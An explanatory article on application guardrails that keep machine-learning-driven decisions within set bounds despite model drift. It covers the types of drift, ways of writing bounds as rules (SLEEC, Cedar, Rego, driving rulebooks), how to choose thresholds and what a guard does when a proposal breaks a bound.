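# Application guardrails: keeping automated decisions within set bounds when the underlying models drift

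## What an application guardrail is and why model drift calls for one

An application guardrail is a limit on what a deployed computer system may finally do, together with the mechanism that enforces the limit or raises an alert when the system reaches it. The systems in question act on predictions from a machine-learning model, a program that gets its behaviour from patterns in past data and not from rules that a programmer wrote out. A guardrail may cap how fast a car drives, how many discount offers a shop sends or what price a website charges, and the cap holds whatever the model proposes. (Many people know the word "guardrail" from chatbots, where it means a filter on unwanted text. Application guardrails concern actions and their results.)

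Such limits matter most when a model drifts. Drift is a change, whether in the data, the world, the software that prepares the data or the version of the model, that makes the model behave differently than it did in testing. The limit need not change when the model does, because it is based on something outside the model, such as a budget, a law or the stopping distance of a car.

### From a page visit to a discount

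*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on monitoring machine-learning models, uses an invented online shop as its running example. The shop wants to know which customers are about to leave ("churn") so that it can send them a discount.

The shop's software records page visits in one table and keeps facts about users, such as their age, in another. A data pipeline, a series of scripts that runs on a schedule, joins the two tables and computes features, the numbers that the model takes as input, such as average sessions per week. The model turns each customer's features into a churn-risk score. The score affects the customer only when a separate piece of software, the decision policy, turns it into an action. The policy may be as simple as "send a discount to every customer whose score is above 0.7". The discount changes what customers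 do next, and their behavior becomes new data.

In this chain the churn model is the upstream model, and sending the discount is the downstream decision. Real policies are often more complex than a single threshold. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. One participant guessed that their organisation had about a hundred times as many decision rules as models. Some teams' policies combined the outputs of several models, and some fed their decisions into further models. A fault at any stage can therefore lead to a wrong action.

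### What can drift, and why

The survey classifies drift by which probability distribution changes. X denotes the features, Ŷ the model's predictions and Y what customers later do.

- Feature drift is a change in the inputs: P_old(X) ≠ P_new(X). Younger customers visit fewer pages than they did.
- Prediction drift is a change in the outputs: P_old(Ŷ) ≠ P_new(Ŷ). The average churn-risk score creeps up.
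- Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes: P_old(Y | X) ≠ P_new(Y | X). Customers who visit twice a week used to stay, and now they leave.

A fixed model computes its predictions from the features alone, so its predictions drift only if the features do. Concept drift can occur without either changing. Suppose the same sort of customers keep visiting the shop in the same way, but more of them now leave for a reason outside the data. The features X and the predictions Ŷ look the same as before, but the predictions are now wrong. The number of offers also stays the same, so a cap on offers would not catch this failure. It would only limit how many badly aimed discounts the shop sends.

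Knowing which distribution moved does not tell an engineer what moved it. Leest and colleagues imagine that page visits from younger users suddenly drop and set off an alert. Three explanations compete, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | What happened | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passing change in the world | A marketing campaign for older shoppers skews the traffic | Wait |
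| Lasting change in the world | A competitor's flash sale shifts how younger users behave | Retrain the model |
| Pipeline fault | A table's layout changes without notice, and stale features reach the model | Repair the pipeline |

Pipeline faults are not the minor case. Data integrity problems were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven focus groups.

Drift can also arrive with a new version of a model that somebody else maintains. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers on the long-term cost of running such systems, warns about input signals that come from another team's model, because that team may update the signal at any time. Even an improvement can do harm. If the old signal was miscalibrated, the model that uses it has probably fitted itself to the error, so an unannounced correction makes its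 output less accurate. The paper adds that a decision threshold set by hand may stop being valid once the model updates on new data. The same applies to a shop that buys its churn scores from a supplier. If the supplier's new version gives higher scores across the board, the 0.7 threshold catches more customers and the shop sends more discounts, although no customer has changed and no script has failed. The shop can keep a frozen copy of the old version until it has vetted the new one, but it then relies on a staler model and has more versions to maintain.

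### Why drift often goes unseen

A shop usually cannot check each score against what the customer did, or cannot do so in time to catch a failing model early. In the survey's example, the labels, which record who actually left, arrive a month late. The offers also make the labels harder to interpret, because nobody can tell whether a customer who took the discount and stayed would have left without it. Teams in two of the focus groups got around this by taking no action on a small share of cases and watching what happened. In two other groups, regulation or business risk ruled that out.

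Without labels, teams monitor features and predictions instead, which produces false alarms. Traffic shifts constantly with holidays and campaigns, and most of these shifts are harmless. One team in the focus groups had learned to react only when several signals moved together, such as missing values in a feature along with a shift in the predictions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, notes that prediction drift is visible without labels but does not by itself establish that the model has got worse. Concept drift usually does mean a worse model, but only two of the 94 sources monitored it, fewer than for any other property.

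A monitor that looks for shifts by comparing this week with last week will miss a fault present in both. One practitioner told the focus group about a filter in a data script that excluded a quarter of the data, which the team noticed "after a few months". Overall averages also hide failures that affect only one group of customers.

### How much models degrade

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) ran a fraud detector over four successive time windows without retraining it. The detector was an isolation forest, an algorithm that flags records which are easy to separate from the rest. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are fraud) and recall (the share of frauds that are flagged), fell from 0.27 to 0.20, a decline the paper puts at 24%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall across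 all thresholds, fell by 46%.

The steepest fall came between the second and third windows, when the fraud rate also dropped, from 3.49% to 3.13%. Rarer fraud lowers precision even if the detector ranks cases as well as before, so some of the loss may not reflect a worse model. But the fraud rate fell by only about a tenth, far too little to account for a loss of nearly half. Retrained models kept an F1 advantage of 6.4% to 9.5% over the untouched model but still declined, and in the last window the best of them reached 0.22, against 0.20 for the untouched model. The detector was weak from the start, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over to other systems.

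Model performance does seem to decline over time across domains and model types. *Drift Happens* (2026) covers three domains with long time-stamped records and a range of models, from simple baselines to pretrained transformers (the architecture behind current language models). Each model was trained on data up to some date and tested on earlier and later periods, and performance deteriorated as the gap between training and test widened. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, and 70% had encountered problems with models in production. Declining or incorrect model outputs were the first theme in their answers, at 38%.

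So a team should expect its model to get worse at some point, and it cannot count on noticing promptly or on retraining to restore the model fully. This is the practical reason to limit the action itself.

### What the system should do, as opposed to what it usually does

The survey by Leest and colleagues distinguishes between nominal and normative properties, which is its most important distinction for guardrails. Nominal properties describe what data look like under normal conditions. For example, a customer's weekly activity cannot exceed 168 hours, the length of a week. Normative properties set the boundaries of intended operation, such as a rule that a shop should not send offers to more than 10% of its users. Someone at the shop has to set that limit as a financial decision, because past data cannot determine it.

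One e-commerce team in the focus groups knew that about 5% of its model's predictions should be positive, and it treated a jump to 20% as a clear sign that something was wrong with the population or the model. This check is useful, but the 5% is an observation about customers. If customers really change, the figure goes out of date and the check raises false alarms. The cap on offers, by contrast, needs no new estimate when customers change, though the shop may decide to spend more.

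Normative rules can apply at two points in the chain. An inference guardrail checks the model's inputs or predictions before they lead to a decision. It might, for example, block a classification when the model's confidence falls below a required level. An application guardrail constrains the action that comes out of the decision policy. According to the survey, its purpose is to ensure safety and compliance "even when upstream models degrade or drift". Some of the rules in the survey override the model's decision, while others only raise an alert. Rules can also depend on outside conditions that the model never receives as input. In autonomous driving, for example, the permitted speed may fall as rainfall increases.

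Where a guardrail sits matters because a system can pass every inference check and still do the wrong thing. Every churn score may lie between 0 and 1 and come with high confidence, yet the policy may still turn the scores into far too many discounts. The fault may even lie in the policy itself, and checks on predictions won't find it if the predictions are fine. A practitioner in the focus groups described configuration changes that were technically valid, with the system behaving normally, but that resulted in a logically wrong action.

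Other authors use "guardrail" to cover different things, which makes the literature confusing to search. SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, groups checks into input, output, operational and governance guardrails. It shares the general principle that guardrails bound what the system may do "independently of what the model predicts". But in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, "guardrail enforcement" has the chatbot sense of blocking, masking or repairing content that violates a policy.

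### Action limits and prescriptions

The idea of an application guardrail is older than the name. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues briefly recommended "action limits" for systems that act in the real world, such as those that bid on items or mark messages as spam. They wrote that engineers should set and enforce these limits as a sanity check, make them broad enough not to trigger spuriously, and automatically alert a person when the system hits one. The recommendation appears in a section on changes in the external world, alongside advice to compare the distribution of predicted labels with that of observed labels and to monitor upstream data sources. They also warned that relying on a person to answer an alert can be brittle when time is short, and said that an automated response is often well worth building.

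The passage does not specify where the number should come from. An engineer who wants a limit that rarely triggers might add a margin to the system's usual behaviour, but that makes the limit a nominal property again. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, argues against this. Anomaly detection, the standard way to find odd behaviour, learns a model of normal behaviour from data and flags departures from it. Onnes points out that a model of intended behaviour learned from data in the same way would just be another model of the same process, much like the one under supervision. It could be used to identify what is unusual, but not what is wrong. The expectations therefore have to come from people outside the system, as what Onnes calls prescriptions.

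Onnes gives two examples of this. A system that recommends treatments may learn from the records of several hospitals, then have to work in one hospital with its own protocols. A lender may want its automated loan decisions to be and stay fair, but if the training data contains no notion of fairness, the model won't either. In both cases, a monitor needs information that the model lacks. Onnes suggests norms as one source of this information. Norms are the rules a group accepts about who ought to do what, and when.

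The argument establishes only that the bound does not automatically inherit the model's errors. Onnes concedes that someone still has to choose which norms the system should follow. Prescriptions are also not wholly independent of the model, because people form their expectations by looking at the same process that produced the training data. If that process changes, the prescription can become outdated too.

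### A thin research base

Application guardrails have attracted little research. Leest and colleagues found the pattern in 5 of the 94 studies they reviewed. Of these five, Sculley and colleagues give a few sentences of engineering advice, and Onnes presents a conceptual framework without an experiment. Two more, both from 2023, concern autonomous vehicles, and the fifth is a 2024 case study of safeguards around models in ordinary software. The count probably understates how much companies use guardrails, because the survey covered only peer-reviewed work from 2009 to 2024 and excluded practitioners' reports and company blogs. Leest and colleagues also state that they did not evaluate or compare the effectiveness of the patterns they catalogued, so the survey doesn't show whether guardrails work.

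Evidence on monitoring more broadly is not much better. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present an approach or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. In four of the seven focus group sessions, teams tracked the actions their systems took, such as how often the system intervened. But the catalogue of what teams formally captured lists no explicit assertions about actions, only about features and the predicted target, in two sessions each. Many of these teams had business rules, but they seem to have lacked a separate statement of the outcomes those rules, taken together, must never produce.

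The case for application guardrails thus rests mainly on logic. A guard is the component that compares each proposed action with the bound. If it lets through only actions within the bound, every action taken stays within the bound, however badly the model has drifted. This holds only as long as the guard works and the bound is the right one.

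## Writing a bound as a rule and choosing its number

A guard can enforce a bound only if a program can evaluate it, and most bounds start as a sentence in a budget or a protocol. Take the online shop's rule that no more than 10% of users should get an offer. The sentence leaves open whether "users" means everyone with an account or everyone who visited recently, what period the 10% covers, and whether a customer who gets three offers counts once or three times. Suppose the shop decides to count people, per calendar month, against the number of active accounts on the first of the month, which is 50,000. If n customers have already had an offer this month, the guard lets an offer to a new customer through only when

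n + 1 ≤ 0.10 × 50,000 = 5,000.

These choices affect the cap as much as the 10% does. If the shop counted all 200,000 of its accounts, including dormant ones, the cap would be four times as high. Fixing the count on the first of the month also prevents a fault in the user table from changing the cap mid-month.

### From a value to a rule

Some requirements are much harder to express as a number because they start from a value, such as autonomy, that no sensor measures. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs and has to adapt when the patient changes their consent. The engineers use consent as a proxy for autonomy. They write a goal that records where the requirement comes from (health and data-protection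 regulation, medical ethics), the condition to achieve and the event that triggers it. They then break the goal into tasks, such as obtaining consent for full tracking, and software translates the tasks into rules.

Errors can creep in between the prose and the logic. The paper describes the consent goal in prose as "Restrict monitoring to patient-authorized vital signs only". The formula beside it is

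for every sensor s: (ConsentStatus = Full and s ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ not Monitor(s).

The arrow means "implies", so the formula's restriction applies only when consent is full. A patient who has agreed only to partial monitoring presumably needs the restriction most, but the formula doesn't cover them. Another rule has to protect that patient, and a lawyer who read only the prose would have no reason to look for one.

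The rules are written in SLEEC, a language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, whose basic pattern is "when trigger then response". Writers can add "within" for a deadline, "unless" for an exception and "otherwise" for a substitute response (*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, 2024). *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) gives a typical rule: when somebody asks for the curtain to be opened, open it within 30 minutes, unless the user is underdressed.

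"Unless" is harder to formalize than it looks. Let p stand for "the robot opens the curtain" and q and r for two exceptions. According to *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), earlier formalizations of SLEEC read "p unless q" as "p or q, or both". With two exceptions, this reading can produce either p ∨ q ∨ r or (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and", and the two formulas are not equivalent. If the curtain stays shut and only one exception applies, the robot has complied with p ∨ q ∨ r but violated (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r). The paper therefore replaces "unless" with an explicit if–then–else structure. Its own example adds an exception for a user who is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens the curtain after all. Once someone has made the request, the rule becomes:

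1. If the user is highly distressed, open the curtain.
2. Otherwise, if the user is underdressed, leave it shut.
3. Otherwise, open it.

The order of the tests now determines which exception applies. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) turns such rules into a model that runs alongside the system. A library function builds each rule from a trigger, a basic obligation and a list of exceptions with their own obligations. Each step of the model executes the rules that apply. Designers can add invariants, which are formulas that must hold in every state.

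### The admissible set

The admissible set contains every action that satisfies all the rules in the present situation:

A(s, e) = { a : gᵢ(a, s, e) ≤ 0 for every rule i }.

Here a is an action, s is the state of the system, including its past actions, and e stands for outside conditions such as the weather. The function gᵢ measures how far the action would exceed the limit in rule i. For the shop's cap, g is n + 1 − 5,000 if the action is sending an offer to a new customer. When n reaches 5,000, the set no longer includes sending that offer but still includes withholding it.

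The model's prediction does not appear in the definition, so drift can't change which actions are admissible as long as s and e don't come from the drifting model. Adding a rule can only shrink the set of admissible actions or leave it unchanged. With enough rules, the set may be empty.

### Five forms of bound

Most bounds take one of five forms. The numbers in these examples are made up.

| Form | Formula | Example |
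| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on a single action | a ≤ L | No discount exceeds 20% |
| Total over a period | a₁ + a₂ + … + aₜ ≤ B | The shop gives away at most €40,000 in discounts a month |
| Ratio between groups | (k₁/n₁) ÷ (k₂/n₂) ≥ τ | A lender's approval rate for one group is at least 0.8 times its rate for another |
| Limit that depends on an outside variable | v ≤ v_max(w) | A car's top speed v falls as rainfall w increases |
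| Order or time | G(offer → no further offer for 30 days) | A customer who gets an offer gets no other for 30 days |

In the ratio, k is the number of approvals and n the number of applicants in each group. The last formula uses temporal logic, which adds time operators to ordinary logic. G means "at all times". A second operator, F, means "at some time", so the curtain rule becomes G((request ∧ not underdressed) → F≤30 min open).

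A guard can check a limit on a single action without any memory. To check a limit on a total, it needs a counter of the actions the system carried out, since the policy may have proposed many more. If a limit depends on an outside variable, the guard needs its own source for that variable. The rainfall rule, which comes from Leest and colleagues, is useful because a vision model trained in dry weather may not detect that conditions have changed. Limits that depend on visibility can take the same form.

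A guard that can only refuse proposals can't enforce a bound that requires an action. The curtain rule is one such bound, because blocking every wrong action still leaves the curtain shut when the 30 minutes are up. In the churn example of Leest and colleagues, the team's limits on offers are also meant to avoid leaving campaign capacity unused, which implies a minimum as well as a maximum. To enforce bounds like these, the guard must be able to act itself or alert a person.

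Ratios are the most awkward form because they describe many decisions together. Suppose a lender's underlying approval rate is 50% for two groups, and it sees 50 applicants from each. By chance alone, the ratio of one group's observed approval rate to the other's will fall below 0.8 about 13% of the time. With 1,000 applicants from each group this would almost never happen, so the rule needs a minimum sample as well as a threshold. It is also unclear what the guard should block. It could restore the ratio by refusing more people in the favoured group, but that would hurt them without helping anyone. For ratios, alerting a person is usually better than an automatic veto.

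### Languages for writing the rules

The simplest option is ordinary code, which can express all five forms, but the rules tend to end up scattered through the application. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a small to-do-list program that checks permissions through four nested conditions. A programmer could easily drop a "not" or nest a condition wrongly, and according to the paper, such mistakes account for four of the top 25 security weaknesses of 2023. An auditor has to read the application's source code to find out what it allows, and changing a rule means changing the program.

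Policy languages move the rules into separate files, and the application asks an engine for a decision before it acts. Cedar, which Amazon Web Services developed, is designed for permissions: who may do what to which resource. The shop's cap fits if the application treats each offer as a request:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"SendOffer", resource)
when { context.customersOffered >= context.offerCap };
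```

Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy. Its policies have no side effects and no general loops, so they always terminate and their order makes no difference. These restrictions also mean that a policy cannot keep a count. The application has to maintain the running total and supply it with each request, so part of the guardrail is outside Cedar.

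*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine ignores any policy that raises an error, which can make a guardrail fail. If the application doesn't supply `customersOffered`, the cap above raises an error, Cedar ignores it, and a general "permit" policy lets the offer through. It is safer to put the cap inside the "permit" policy, as a condition for sending any offer. Cedar then refuses the request if the cap raises an error, unless another policy permits it. Cedar also has a validator that compares policies with a declared list of attributes and catches most such errors before deployment.

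Cedar's restrictions make it possible to analyze policies automatically. A compiler translates the policies into formulas for a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver can then determine whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests, and produce a counterexample if they don't. Cutler and colleagues describe a rewrite of the to-do-list policies that was meant to stop interns from creating lists. The solver found that the new policies also stopped an intern from viewing their own lists, which the old ones had allowed. In their tests, encoding and solving such questions took 75 milliseconds on average. A team that tidies up its spending rules could use the same method to show that it hasn't loosened them by accident.

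Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, can express more than Cedar, including recursive searches through data and a team's own scheme for resolving conflicts. But it has no built-in notion of "allow" or "deny", so each author invents one and later readers have to work it out. Cutler and colleagues, who built Cedar, describe their comparison of the two languages' readability as subjective. Software can analyse Cedar policies precisely, which is a better reason to prefer Cedar than its speed. Cutler and colleagues found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three example applications, but the difference is irrelevant to most guardrails. In the test where they report Rego's times in detail, its median rose to 0.7 milliseconds at the largest size, which is fast enough for sending discounts.

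For rules about order and time, SLEEC and temporal logic are the natural choice. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that checks a set of SLEEC rules for five problems:

- A vacuous conflict, where triggering a rule always leads to a violation of some rule.
- A situational conflict, where two rules clash in some feasible situation.
- A redundant rule.
- Over-restriction, where no behaviour can both achieve a desired purpose and obey every rule.
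- Insufficiency, where the system can obey every rule and still do something undesirable.

Lawyers and ethicists can read the rules but have more trouble with the checkers' output. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports that an earlier checker's counterexamples are hard for people without a technical background to interpret. This somewhat weakens the case for a readable language, because they are the people who have to decide which of two conflicting rules should take priority.

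Goal models, such as the one for the sensor network, record why a rule exists and which value it serves. They don't enforce anything until somebody translates them into rules.

| Language | What it can express | What software can check in advance | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary code | All five forms | Little in general, so teams rely on tests | Hard to audit |
| Cedar | Conditions on one request | Whether two rule sets allow the same requests | No memory of past actions |
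| Rego | Conditions on one request, plus searches through data | Less than for Cedar | Harder to read and predict |
| SLEEC and temporal logic | Order, deadlines and exceptions | Conflicts, redundancy and gaps | Counterexamples are hard to read |
| Goal models | The purpose behind each rule | Conflicts, after translation into rules | No enforcement |

An organization with three or four caps probably needs only a small, separate module of ordinary code. Specialized rule languages become worth using when many people write rules or when the rules interact.

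### Ranking rules that conflict

Rules that are each reasonable can together leave a system with no permitted action. Silva Junior and colleagues found such a case in the sensor network. One rule requires outdoor tracking to be under way within 300 seconds of its start. Another forbids outdoor tracking once the system has applied the patient's switch to partial consent. If the patient switches while outdoor tracking is starting up, the controller cannot satisfy both rules and gets stuck.

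One solution is to rank the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a score r(x) ≥ 0 for how badly it violates the rule, with 0 for full compliance. An outcome is a whole course of events, including the movements of other road users.

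The score has to reflect how badly the car breaks the rule. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed, so that less speeding always gives a better score. If the score were simply 0 when the car always stays below 45 and 1 otherwise, slowing down after exceeding the limit once would not improve it.

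Under this ranking, outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. Suppose a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can either hit it or swerve across a double line into an empty lane. Swerving violates the lane rule more but the collision rule less, and the collision rule ranks higher, so the car swerves.

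The ranking of rules can decide what the car hits. In one experiment, researchers fed the planning software false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that path gave it more room to brake. When the researchers ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices, and that regulation should set priorities for safety and liability after a public debate.

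A rulebook need not rank every pair of rules. If nobody has decided whether keeping in lane outranks keeping clear of a parked car, the manufacturer can choose either. Designers can add priorities later without overturning any strict preference already in the rulebook. They can also add a new rule at the bottom without reversing earlier decisions, but a rule inserted higher up may reverse them. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. The company estimated that complete coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

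Ranking also limits the damage from drift. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some parameters from data, such as how much room local drivers leave when they pass an obstacle. A learned clearance can drift, but if the collision rule sits above it and does not depend on learned parameters, a bad clearance value can't make the planner choose a path with a collision over one without. However, because the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it, a rule near the top that responds to trivial differences can make the whole system behave badly.

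A rulebook alone does not guarantee that the car stays within any bound. It ranks outcomes from better to worse without forbidding any, because sometimes every available outcome is bad. Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish non-negotiable hard constraints, such as safety and certification, from softer values, such as privacy, which people may trade off in context. This suggests that guardrails could use hard constraints to define the admissible set of actions and use a ranking to choose among them, turning to the full ranking only if the set is empty.

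### Choosing the number

Past data can show how often a proposed limit would trip when nothing is wrong and how long it would take to detect a real change, but they cannot set the number in a bound such as a legal cap on prices.

Suppose a system takes an average of 1,000 actions a day, with a standard deviation of 50, and the daily counts roughly follow a normal distribution. A limit of 1,150 is three standard deviations above the average. The chance of exceeding it on an ordinary day is 0.00135, so it trips by chance about once in 740 days. False trips become more frequent when a company has many limits, such as one for each product and region. With 200 independent limits like this one, it would have 200 × 0.00135 = 0.27 false trips a day, or about one every four days.

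Now suppose that drift raises the average by 10%, to 1,100. The limit is then only one standard deviation above the average, and it trips on about 16% of days. The average wait for the first trip is six days, and there is a 30% chance that a whole week passes without one. Moving the limit makes one problem better and the other worse:

| Daily limit | False trips, one limit | False trips, 200 limits | Share of days that trip after a 10% rise | Average wait for the first trip |
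| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,100 | One in 44 days | Four or five a day | 50% | 2 days |
| 1,150 | One in 740 days | One every four days | 16% | 6 days |
| 1,200 | One in 86 years | One every five months | 2% | 44 days |

The right limit depends on the costs of surplus actions and false trips. Suppose each surplus action costs €5, so that a 10% rise wastes €500 a day, and such a rise happens once a year. Lowering the limit from 1,150 to 1,100 catches the rise about 4.3 days sooner, saving €2,150, but adds about eight false trips a year. The lower limit is therefore worthwhile if a false trip costs less than about €275. That is clearly the case if a false trip only means that an engineer looks at a chart for ten minutes, but probably not if it halts a profitable campaign for a day.

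False trips also do less visible harm. Leest and colleagues list alert fatigue, which follows from poorly calibrated thresholds, among the main problems of monitoring. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, warn that a guard that intervenes too often reduces confidence in the system's stability and may constrain the model so much that it becomes less effective. They list guards that are too sensitive and guards that are not sensitive enough as possible causes of unsafe behaviour, and recommend simulating the wider system to analyse the trade-off early in design.

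A limit on a longer period can improve the trade-off for slow drift. If the days are independent, the weekly total averages 7,000 with a standard deviation of 132, because random daily ups and downs partly cancel. A weekly limit of 7,397, also three standard deviations above the average, trips by chance about once in 740 weeks. After a 10% rise, it has about a 99% chance of tripping in the first full week, compared with 70% for the daily limit of 1,150. The weekly limit is worse at catching a brief spike, because a single day of 1,300 actions in an otherwise average week brings the total to only 7,300. A team worried about both drift and spikes would set both limits.

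False trips will be more frequent in practice than these figures, because real counts shift with weekends and promotions and have more extreme days than a normal distribution allows. Limits in one company also tend to trip together, since a busy holiday raises sales in every region. This doesn't change the average number of false trips, but it bunches them, so the team may have quiet months and then thirty alerts in a morning.

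The trade-off between false trips and slow detection applies more to alerts than to hard limits. If the budget allows 1,300 actions a day, the hard limit should be 1,300. A 10% rise to 1,100 actions will hardly ever trip it, which is fine because the shop can afford that many. A team that wants to know about such a rise can add an alert at 1,150, though this alert is a nominal check and can become outdated. If the budget allows only 1,050 actions, the limit will trip on 16% of ordinary days. Those trips are not false, because the decision policy is proposing more actions than the shop can afford, and raising the limit to stop the trips would let the shop overspend.

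### Norms that resist rules

All this assumes that someone can write the norm down completely, which nobody can do for some important norms. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that a guard on behaviour is not feasible where designers can't easily define an envelope of acceptable behaviour, and that the same behaviour may be acceptable in some circumstances but not others. The problem is worse close to the model, where a small change in the input may produce a large change in the output. Fairness is difficult for a different reason, which no choice of rule language helps with. Onnes notes that it is unclear what "fair" would mean for loan decisions.

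A partial bound can still prevent some harm. Bloomfield and colleagues note that developers usually know the permitted ranges of a system's variables, so a guard can at least catch values far outside them. Monitoring a model's outputs can also reveal some problems, such as results skewed by unrepresentative training data or a model that no longer fits its environment. Onnes also presents norms as only a partial representation of intended behaviour.

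This reply is persuasive when a failure affects something the guard can measure. If drift makes a lender's model start refusing most applicants from one group, a ratio rule will catch it, even if the lender has no full theory of fairness. But suppose the lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants in each group, choosing the best risks in one group and picking at random in the other. The ratio of approval rates is 1, yet creditworthy people in the second group lose out to people who can't repay. The rule detects only one symptom of unfairness, so a lender who treats it as a definition of fairness will miss the others.

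Partial bounds can also cause harm, because a rule never adds actions to the admissible set but may remove the safest one. An absolute ban on crossing a double line is reasonable on nearly every road, but it would force the car in the earlier example to hit the obstacle. The checks in *LEGOS-SLEEC* for over-restriction and insufficiency can expose rules that forbid too much or too little before deployment, but only for purposes and concerns that somebody has written down.

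## Choosing what happens when a decision breaks the bound

A guard needs a rule for what to do when a proposal falls outside the admissible set. If the online shop's policy proposes a 35% discount and the cap is 20%, the guard could record the breach but allow the discount, refuse it, cut it to 20%, apply an older discount rule, ask a manager, or shut the discount system down. The choice depends mostly on how fast the harm arrives and whether doing nothing is safe.

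| Response | What it needs | What it costs | When it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert only | Somebody who reads the alert and can act on it | Breaches continue in the meantime | The harm is fast or permanent |
| Block | A point at which the guard can still refuse | Useful actions, along with harmful ones | Doing nothing is dangerous or forbidden |
| Correct to the nearest allowed action | A sensible measure of "near" | The fault becomes harder to see | The proposal is wrong in kind, not in size |
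| Switch to a fallback | A simpler method in working order | Poorer decisions | The fallback can't recover from the present state |
| Hand to a person | Time, information and enough staff | Delay and labour | Decisions come too fast or in too great a number |
| Stop the system | A safe state to stop in | Everything the system was doing well | Stopping is itself dangerous |

### Alerting and blocking

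Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, propose guardrails for machine-learning models inside an operating system, the software that manages a computer's processor, memory and storage. They would use alerts alone for loose guardrails that give early warning of problems such as a shift in a model's inputs. They would not rely on alerts for severe problems, such as an output outside its permitted range.

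Sometimes a guard can only raise an alert, because it detects the action too late to stop it. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes this problem in Linux security monitors. A monitor attaches to "hooks", points in the operating system's core where extra code can run. It can refuse an operation at some hooks but only observe it at others. The leading industry tools don't distinguish between the two kinds when someone writes a rule, so a rule that appears to forbid an operation may only log it. Linux's own monitors can either print a message or halt the whole machine. The shop could make the same mistake by placing its guard after the email service, where it could count the offers but not take any back.

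Blocking a decision is the simplest way to enforce a bound, and it works well when inaction is harmless, as when a customer gets no discount. It is dangerous when the system has to act, as when a car needs a steering command in a bend. Blocking alone also can't satisfy the curtain rule.

Blocking decisions once a running total reaches its cap also favours customers who are flagged earlier. If the shop reaches its cap of 5,000 customers on the 20th of the month, nobody who becomes a churn risk after that gets an offer, however strong the case. Drift makes this worse, because a model whose scores have crept upwards fills the cap sooner by including customers who were never going to leave.

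### Correcting to the nearest allowed action

A guard can keep part of a proposal by replacing it with the closest action in the admissible set A. If p is the proposal, the guard carries out

a* = the a in A that minimises ‖a − p‖²,

where ‖a − p‖² is the squared distance between the two actions. Mathematicians call this a projection. If p is already in A, the guard leaves it alone. If the bound is a single upper limit, projection just means cutting the number down to the limit. When A includes its own boundary and is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, there is exactly one nearest action.

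Suppose two of the shop's campaigns share a limit of 100 offers a day. The model behind campaign 1 proposes 80 offers and the model behind campaign 2 proposes 60, which makes 140. The guard has to minimise

(a₁ − 80)² + (a₂ − 60)², subject to a₁ + a₂ ≤ 100 and a₁, a₂ ≥ 0.

The best solution uses the whole limit, so the two cuts must add up to 40. For a fixed total, the sum of two squares is smallest when the two numbers are equal, so each campaign loses 20 offers. Other rules divide the shortage differently:

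| Rule | Campaign 1 | Campaign 2 | Squared distance from the proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection | 60 | 40 | 800 |
| Proportional scaling | 57.1 | 42.9 | 816 |
| Block the joint proposal | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check campaign 1 first, then block campaign 2 | 80 | 0 | 3,600 |

Projection takes the same number of offers from each campaign, which favours the larger one because it keeps 75% of its proposal while the smaller keeps 67%. Projection can also cut a very small proposal to zero. With proposals of 120 and 10, it gives 100 and 0, while proportional scaling gives about 92 and 8. Scaling cuts every proposal by the same percentage, so it preserves the ratio between campaigns. Blocking both campaigns gives up a day's offers as a precaution, on the assumption that the excess is evidence of a fault. Checking one campaign at a time favours whichever is checked first.

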